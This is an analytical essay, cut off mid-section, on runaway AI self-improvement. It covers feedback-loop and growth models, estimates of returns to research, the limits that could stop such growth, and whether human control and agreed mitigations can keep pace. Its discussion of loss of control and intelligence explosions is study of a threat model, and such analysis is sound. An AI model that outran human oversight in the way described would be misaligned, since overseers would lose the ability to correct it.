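# Runaway technological growth: judging whether it can be controlled, and finding mitigations all parties accept

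## Runaway growth, control and mitigation: the basic ideas

Runaway technological growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, until some limit stops it, because a technology speeds up its own development. This can happen directly, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. It can also happen through competition, as when one country's new missile gives a rival reason to build a better one, which then gives the first country reason to hurry. People worried about runaway growth in nuclear energy, and later in genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The main case today is artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do part of the research used to build their successors.

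Anyone dealing with runaway growth must judge whether people can still control it. If they cannot, or soon will not be able to, the next task is to find a mitigation, a measure that reduces the danger. Every company or state able to defeat the mitigation must be willing to accept it. Both tasks require a little engineering and some arithmetic.

### Feedback and growth

Positive feedback is a process whose output increases its own further growth. A microphone in front of the loudspeaker it feeds can produce it. The microphone picks up a faint noise from the speaker, the amplifier strengthens it, and the speaker emits it again. If the two are about three and a half metres apart, each trip round the loop takes about a hundredth of a second. If each trip made the sound 10 per cent stronger, it would be nearly 14,000 times stronger after one second. In practice, the amplifier reaches its maximum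 output long before that, and the audience hears a howl.

If someone turns the amplifier down until each trip leaves the sound 10 per cent weaker, the noise dies away even though the wiring is the same. We therefore learn very little from knowing only that a loop exists. We also need to know how much each trip adds and how long it takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a trip the "generation time" and argues that people who model AI progress have neglected it.

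In negative feedback, by contrast, the output of a process holds back its further growth. When an early steam engine ran too fast, the weights on its governor swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. Much of what people call governing a technology is an attempt to add negative feedback through human decisions. Somebody notices a harm, and the finding leads somebody else to slow or redirect the work.

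Growth itself comes in kinds that look alike at first and then separate. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 each year) | Exponential (doubles each year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×4, then ×8 ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 36 quadrillion |

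The columns differ in the percentage added each year. In the linear column it falls from 100 per cent in the first year to 10 per cent in the tenth, and in the exponential column it stays at 100 per cent. In the last column it climbs from 100 to 300 to 700 per cent and so on. Only this last pattern is runaway growth in the strict sense, and only if positive feedback causes the climb. The loudspeaker howl gains a fixed 10 per cent per trip, so it is only exponential.

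In an even more extreme pattern, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit within two years, and the curve goes to infinity. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this (the last column of the table always has a finite value), and that reaching infinity in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit would stop the growth first, much as overcrowding ends exponential growth in an animal population. This is only partly reassuring, because growth may level off many orders of magnitude above where it started.

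### Where the worry came from

John von Neumann, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission and a designer of early computers, argued in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that since the eighteenth century, cheaper energy, easier control over people's actions and faster communication had each made the other two more effective. Human reactions and habits had not sped up to match, so societies had used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time. This expansion had given them room to absorb the tensions that new technology caused. By 1955 that room was running out, because the earth is finite. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

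Von Neumann offered no remedy beyond "patience, flexibility, intelligence" and a long run of small correct decisions. He did not measure the acceleration or the speed at which institutions adapt, so his central comparison between them rests on his judgement, which had a mixed record. He was far-sighted in noting that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. But he also thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be altering the climate deliberately on an enormous scale.

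The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about accelerating technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Later writers have relied heavily on Ulam's sentence, but it is weak evidence because it reports one conversation from memory, describes only an appearance, and gives no argument. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The memoir also records that von Neumann had thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and that he was wrong.

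Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may understand a machine too late for their criticism to be useful. He granted that they may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task before they do. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall even though the brakes work.

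Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. This shows that a machine can surprise its designer and outdo him at a task. But the programmer could stop the game at any time, so the example does not show a loss of control that would worry a government. Wiener's machines also do not design better machines. The danger he described comes from a gap in speed, and it would exist even if the machine never improved.

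The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of a loop in which machines design better machines. His earliest version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), already described a resulting "explosion" that might end in utopia or extermination. The version people quote is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its products could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

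Good's argument has a gap, because machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast improvements get harder to find compared with how fast the machines get better at finding them, and Good gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still classed growth from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem. Good also got the timing wrong. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

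Writers who quote Good often leave out his paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, which made haste the safe course in his view. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and writers often drop that condition. Good relied on the machine's disposition for safety, while Wiener relied on people being able to follow what a machine was doing in time to step in.

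### Control, and the difference between fast and ungovernable

Control over a technology is the ability to notice a problem, decide what to do and correct it before it becomes irreversible. Each step takes time, and the control lag is the total time from the first sign of a problem to a correction that works.

Wiener saw that control requires timely feedback as well as the power to act. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. In another example, a bottle factory runs automatically at maximum output, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock has bankrupted him.

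That factory's output is steady, but the owner still loses control because six months is longer than his finances can last. The early computer industry grew extremely fast, with no sign that anyone lost control of it. In another article of the period, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase over ten years. Control held because people had time to find out what each new machine did before anything irreversible followed. A technology is ungovernable when the control lag is longer than the time available before the damage becomes permanent, so its speed matters only in relation to that lag.

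Runaway growth is dangerous because a response that is fast enough at first can become too slow. Suppose a regulator needs one year to respond to a problem. In the exponential column of the table, the technology always doubles during that year, so the regulator can learn to allow for it. In the last column, it doubles during the first year but grows 32-fold during the fifth, so the same one-year delay goes from tolerable to hopeless. Acting early would help, but that is when people know least about what a technology will do. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology scholar David Collingridge.

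### AI as the present case

An AI model is a program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning computing hardware and processing. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

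In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities, restate Good's idea for these companies. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems that can do research add to the developer's effective research staff, which then produces better systems that add to it further. This loop differs from older ones in computing partly because each cycle can be shorter. Producing a better chip requires a factory, which can take years, whereas a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues also list frictions that could hold the loop back, including the rising difficulty of new discoveries and the compute that experiments require. They describe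 the evidence that the loop could overcome these frictions as preliminary.

The related term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because authors disagree about how much of the work AI must do for it to apply. Ord uses it for any contribution by AI to making better AI, even if people still do nearly everything and the gains soon taper off. In that broad sense, it is already happening, whether or not an explosion follows.

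### Two tests for a mitigation

People have proposed many ways to restrain such a loop. Ord mentions monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. Any such proposal has to pass two tests.

A mitigation must meet two conditions. First, it must stabilise the process by weakening or slowing the feedback, or by speeding up control, without giving anyone a new reason to rush. Second, every party must accept it, where a party is any company or state whose refusal could defeat the measure. A party accepts when it expects to do at least as well under the agreement as without it. This definition does not require outsiders to consider the agreement fair, or those too small to defeat the measure to consent.

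A complete worldwide ban on research into a dangerous technology would pass the first test if everybody obeyed it, because the loop would stop. Von Neumann explained why it would probably fail the second. Harmful techniques are so close to useful ones that banning them would deprive everyone of something useful, and their military value puts "a competitive premium on infringement". Only a world authority could enforce the ban, and a world able to create that authority would already have settled the disputes that made the ban necessary. He based part of his case on military secrecy, which in his experience kept dangerous knowledge separate for perhaps five years. The comparison is imperfect because a leaked secret can't be recovered, while a ban can survive a violation if the other parties detect it early enough to respond. So his argument, though strong against bans that rely on trust, is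 weaker against bans with inspection.

Suppose the frontier developers all agree to wait six months before releasing any new model. Each might well sign, since the delay binds its rivals equally and it can keep working in the meantime, so the agreement passes the test of acceptance. It fails the test of stability because the feedback loop runs inside the companies, where new models are used for research long before customers see them. The delay would not slow the loop, and it would keep outsiders six months further behind what the developers already have.

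Reporting rules are a harder case. Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain regular figures on how far developers have automated their research, and they list this separately from ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion. The separation seems right, because good figures improve control by shortening the time it takes to notice a problem, but they don't shorten the time it takes to decide on a correction and make it.

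The two tests also affect each other. If one capable party stays outside an agreement, its progress gives the members a reason to leave, and a measure that would stabilise the process if everyone joined may destabilise it instead.

### The order of work

To judge a real case, one can first model the feedback to find the conditions under which growth would run away, then measure the actual process to see whether it meets them. The next step is to compare the speed of the growth with the speed of control. If control is slower, the remaining steps are to choose a mitigation that stabilises the process, find terms that each party prefers to no agreement, check that the parties keep those terms, and decide what happens when one does not. Earlier attempts to restrain nuclear energy, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and ozone-depleting chemicals show how such measures have worked in practice.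 We can use that record to assess current attempts to reach agreement over AI, and to identify which conclusions the evidence supports and which questions are still open.

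## Working out whether a feedback loop will run away

An analyst who suspects runaway growth can start by drawing the loop and marking what improves, what that improvement feeds into, and how long one round takes. "AI improving AI" is too vague a label because it covers several loops that run at very different speeds.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, which Chan and colleagues also describe, AI does a developer's research. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the better chips give AI more compute. In the chip-production loop, robots and AI systems build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so the number of chips rises.

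| Loop | What improves | What it feeds | Main delay in each round | Room left before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other programs | More and better AI researchers on the same chips | About 3 months to train a new model | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | The computing each chip can do | More compute for AI | Many months to refit factories and make new chips | About a millionfold |
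| Chip production | The number of chips | More compute, and better robots to build factories | Years to build a new factory | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software research loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and developers can produce training data by recording their own staff at work. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on in person, and chip production needs robots, which have improved slowly.

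The figures in the last column of the table are little more than educated guesses. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn. Closing that gap would provide the first 100,000-fold improvement. The remaining ten-million-fold improvement would have to come from learning methods better than the brain's, and Forethought is very uncertain about that figure.

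Drawing the loop also shows which inputs lie outside it. If a company doubles its spending on compute, its AI will improve faster even though the feedback is no stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for acceleration that would continue with outside inputs, such as human staff and compute, held constant. A test for runaway growth has to hold those inputs fixed, at least hypothetically.

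### The standard growth model

Many recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, or how much a developer's AI can do with a given amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which efficiency rises. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

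The outcome depends on the other two symbols, λ and β. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52 per cent, because some repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can produce by about 24 per cent.

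With a fixed human staff and any β above zero, percentage growth slows down. Jones explained lasting growth by pointing out that technology had also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. AI offers a much shorter route. Once AI systems can do all the research, the labour available is the compute devoted to it multiplied by its efficiency, or L = C × A. A developer that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

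dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a developer doubles its research labour. Progress speeds up, then slows as ideas get harder to find, and efficiency can double r times before progress falls back to its old rate. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour. So if r is above 1, one doubling of labour leads to more than one further doubling of labour, and growth accelerates.

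The meaning of r varies between papers. Here it always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2. Both exceed 1 in exactly the same cases.

Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that works for more complicated drawings. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The analyst traces every path from efficiency back to its own improvement, multiplies the elasticities along each path, and adds the products. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. In the standard model, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI researchers contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

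*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying. The standard model gives the same result, because δ and C multiply the growth rate but do not appear in the exponent λ − β. A developer that buys more chips will grow faster, but if r is below 1, its growth will still slow afterwards.

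An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that exponent. Suppose AI systems have just taken over all the research, compute is fixed, and efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows efficiency under three values of λ − β.

| Years | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
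| 3 | 217 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | about 38,000 | 81 | 23 |

If the growth rate starts at g₀ (the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1), then after t years it is g = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) g₀ t). When λ − β is 0.2, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 4.1 years, and the time efficiency takes to double falls from 7.6 months to 23 days. When λ − β is zero, the growth rate stays constant, and when it is −0.2, the growth rate falls to half its starting value after 4.6 years.

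After one year the three columns are so close that a modest measurement error could hide which one we are in. By the fourth year the outer two differ by a factor of more than 1,600. How quickly they separate depends on more than r. Halving λ from 0.6 to 0.3 and β from 0.4 to 0.2 leaves r at 1.5 but doubles the time the pace takes to rise tenfold, from 4.1 years to 8.2.

### Loops that reinforce each other

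Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can run away together. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and also 0.6 for chip design, and AI does the research in both. If research labour doubles, software efficiency rises by 0.6 of a doubling, or about 1.5-fold, which alone is too little to double the labour again. But chip efficiency also rises about 1.5-fold, and the better software running on better chips supplies about 2.3 times as much labour, more than enough for the next doubling.

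In this simple case, growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues build on a general theory of such networks from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026). The theory also covers feedback through the wider economy. For example, AI can raise economic output, and the extra output can pay for more compute, which improves AI.

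So a low r for software does not rule out runaway growth. It may only delay it until the chips are available. My sum of 1.2 assumes that better chips are in use immediately, but factories have to make them and developers have to install them. The chip-production loop may be the strongest, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if there are enough raw materials, but it is also the slowest. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at roughly 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent with chip design added and 90 per cent with all three loops. These rough judgements leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Forethought also finds it fairly plausible that all three loops would start at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–24 and become extremely fast only later.

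### Why the curve need not reach infinity

In the first column of the worked example, efficiency reaches infinity after about 4.6 years because the equation treats growth as perfectly smooth, as if every tiny improvement took effect the instant someone found it. A real developer has to train and deploy a new model before it can contribute.

Ord therefore models the process in separate rounds. Each round n takes a generation time Tₙ and raises capability by some finite amount. He proves that the curve has a vertical asymptote, a moment at which it shoots up to infinity, if and only if two conditions hold:

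- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up without limit.

If each round adds a finite amount, capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. Reaching infinity by some date therefore takes infinitely many rounds before that date, which fit only if they shorten fast enough. Halving the length each time is fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on do not fit within any finite period, even though they also shrink towards zero.

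The size of each improvement hardly matters for this purpose. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability soon becomes too large to write down but never reaches infinity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability, then capability reaches infinity in a finite, though long, time. We can't tell from falling doubling times which kind of growth we are seeing, because doubling times also fall when rounds of constant length bring ever larger gains.

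The standard illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the simple version that Ord uses, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. These intervals add up to four years if the pattern continues forever, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

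*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out the original model, which is less tidy. It describes a community of computer scientists, part human and part machine. Spending on computers enlarges the community, and a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. At the start, that cost halves every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that spending, they do so in less than five years, and with a tenth of it, in more than 21 years.

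Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations stop being valid near that point, and he claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. His model also doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find. In it, a community of constant size can keep halving the cost of computing every four years forever, which amounts to setting β to zero.

If no doubling in the simple version can take less than three months, the first five doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. At year 4, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, it is 32 times its starting value. It then grows 16-fold every year.

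Ord thinks there is probably a limit to how short each round of improvement can get. Some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the program that manages its own work, but they change so little of the overall system that he expects the gains to run out quickly. If each round improves capability by a fixed percentage, he expects growth to start at the exponential pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off. The runaway phase would then be a transition between two steady growth rates, but the second may be far higher than any that people have experience managing.

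### What can stop a loop

Growth stops accelerating but stays fast once the time between generations reaches a minimum, and it stops altogether once capability reaches a maximum. Several obstacles could impose one of these limits.

The equation already accounts for diminishing returns, but it assumes that λ and β are constant. Researchers may use up the good ideas within reach and find the next ones much harder to get, which would raise β and could push r below 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant values, and they note that a process can accelerate for a time without accelerating forever. Burtsev likewise finds that rising difficulty can end a self-amplifying period. Difficulty can also fall if someone discovers a new method that opens up easier improvements.

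Developers need compute to train models, to run AI researchers and to carry out the researchers' experiments, and it can run short for any of these. How much a shortage slows progress depends on whether one input can replace another. If AI researchers can learn as much from small experiments as from large ones, a lack of compute for experiments will not hold them back much. If they can't, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

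A lack of high-quality data could also hold back new models, even when better algorithms are available. But Cunningham and colleagues cite research arguing that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further, so data would not become a bottleneck.

Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much a process can speed up, and the limit is easy to calculate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Suppose a research project takes ten months, one of which people spend judging which results are worth pursuing. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a month. The same calculation applies to slow physical processes, such as building a power station or growing cells in a laboratory.

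Such a limit prevents infinite growth, but Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. To conclude that a bottleneck keeps a technology governable, one would need to know how far growth can go before the bottleneck takes effect, and whether the AI systems could find a way round it. They might, for example, learn within a year to do a task that only people can do now.

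Efficiency could also run away while the capabilities people care about do not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, such as those needed to improve AI algorithms, from the broad skills that matter in the rest of the economy. A feedback loop needs only the narrow skills to continue. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not make present methods work in subjects where nobody can quickly and reliably check an answer.

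### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a stronger claim than that there will be a burst of accelerating progress. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

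He first argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that claims of it need exceptionally strong evidence. In a famous 1960 model, world population reached infinity by 2026. Population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who simply extends a curve. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a temporary acceleration, because population growth did accelerate for a long time before it slowed, and a burst of growth that ends well short of a singularity can still be too fast for regulators to keep up with.

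Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but only because research effort rose enough to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty as human researchers, because it comes from the problems themselves.

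All this supports a β above zero, which the standard model already assumes. The question is whether β is larger than λ, and Moore's law suggests the opposite of what Thorstad wants. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, and Forethought arrives at about the same figure for computing per dollar. So one of the best-known examples of falling research productivity is also an example of r far above 1. (The drug figures can't be used in this way, because they count new drugs rather than doublings of anything.)

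There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this reply. First, the figure of five counts equipment as well as thinking, and AI might supply only the thinking, so r for a loop driven by AI labour alone would be lower. Second, the figure describes the past, and Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, if it has not already, as transistors approach the size of atoms and chips become harder to cool and more expensive to make.

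Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Ord replies that the Elo scale used to rate chess players is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Progress can therefore look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it.

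I think this reply removes the chess and Go evidence without showing the opposite. Nobody has established which scale tracks the ability to do AI research. The standard model avoids this problem by counting efficiency, since doubling efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. But as Ord says, the model therefore describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It could be right about an enormous increase in the number of AI researchers even if Thorstad is right that no machine will become thousands of times more intelligent than a person.

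Thorstad's criticism of particular defenders of the hypothesis is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce proportionately more intelligent machines. In support, he compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one comparison from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, suggested that computer copies of human brains might improve rapidly once someone had built the first one. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly but sees no reason to expect them to continue until they reach superintelligence, and Bostrom conceded that diminishing returns might soon set in.

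Ord's mathematics supports the same caution, which applies to sceptics as well. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so returns measured over a limited period cannot show that it will or won't without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten each round.

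## Measuring the feedback in AI research

Anyone applying this model to AI companies needs three figures: the value of r, the share of the research that AI systems already do, and the rate at which the systems are improving. Each can be high while another is low, though people often quote one as though it determined the others. r describes what would happen once AI did all the research, so it could be 2 at a company whose AI does none of it and where no feedback exists yet. If a company automated all its research with an r of 0.5, its progress would fade. Extra chips or staff can also double the actual rate of improvement without any feedback.

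### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI, and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1.

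The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes values below 1, so in the other two subfields the data are compatible with growth that dies away.

Counting authors is also a rough way to measure labour. If a subfield borrowed many of its ideas from a neighbouring one that was growing faster, the count misses some of the growth in labour and r comes out too high. The growth in developers' compute over the same years may raise r further, because some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly when training compute is plentiful but only slightly when it is scarce. A calculation that attributes all the improvement to researchers will therefore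 include some that came from added compute. In a loop driven by software alone, compute stays roughly fixed, so r would be lower than estimates from historical data.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r might be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although one brilliant researcher may solve a problem that no number of mediocre researchers could. The true value could also be higher or lower because existing estimates use the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in reducing these two costs.

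### The projection of a tenfold pace

From these estimates, Chan and colleagues project that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They average the results for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. For the length of the first, they use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. They then add up nine doublings:

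4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that λ and β stay constant, that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality, and that neither compute nor data runs short. The 17 months start when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet. Economists have tested this kind of model only against technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, so it may also fail at the speeds predicted here.

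The averaged λ of 1.40 may be too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard model expects less than a twofold gain because some work is duplicated. The estimate could be this high because it attributes the effect of growing compute to growing staff. Lowering λ to 1, and β with it so that r stays the same, lengthens the projected 17 months to about 23. This change is modest, and the projection depends much more on whether r exceeds 1 once compute stops growing.

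Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the compute problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100 experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. A better algorithm gets more from each unit of compute, but the gain is the same for the largest run as for the experiments. If an experiment has to stay at a tenth of the largest run's size to be informative, the developer can still run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

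Smaller experiments may be enough, since researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models to larger ones, and more research might improve the extrapolation. But some methods that look good in a small model may fail in a large one. A developer could check how often the best method in a small experiment is also the best at full size, and whether that is becoming less common. Until somebody publishes such figures, the 17-month projection is best read as what would happen if small experiments are good enough.

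### The share of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work, so an error in the models' judgement of research could also distort the index.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that if this rise continued, AI would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this extrapolation as one of several methods that agree. But five months of data can't support much of a forecast, and the last tasks AI takes over may be much harder than the first.

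The index is also a poor measure of speed. By the calculation Thorstad uses for bottlenecks, AI that did 26 per cent of the work instantly would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast. The index can also understate the speedup, because it leaves out the help AI gives people with work they still lead. If every researcher had a good enough assistant, a company could double its pace with an index of zero.

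Figures on computer code have a similar problem. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Although coding is only part of research, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding tools have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much now as before 2025, when people wrote most code by hand, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Even if he is right, the company's progress may not have doubled, since researchers who work twice as fast may have to wait longer for compute.

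### METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the actual pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems from several frontier developers. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

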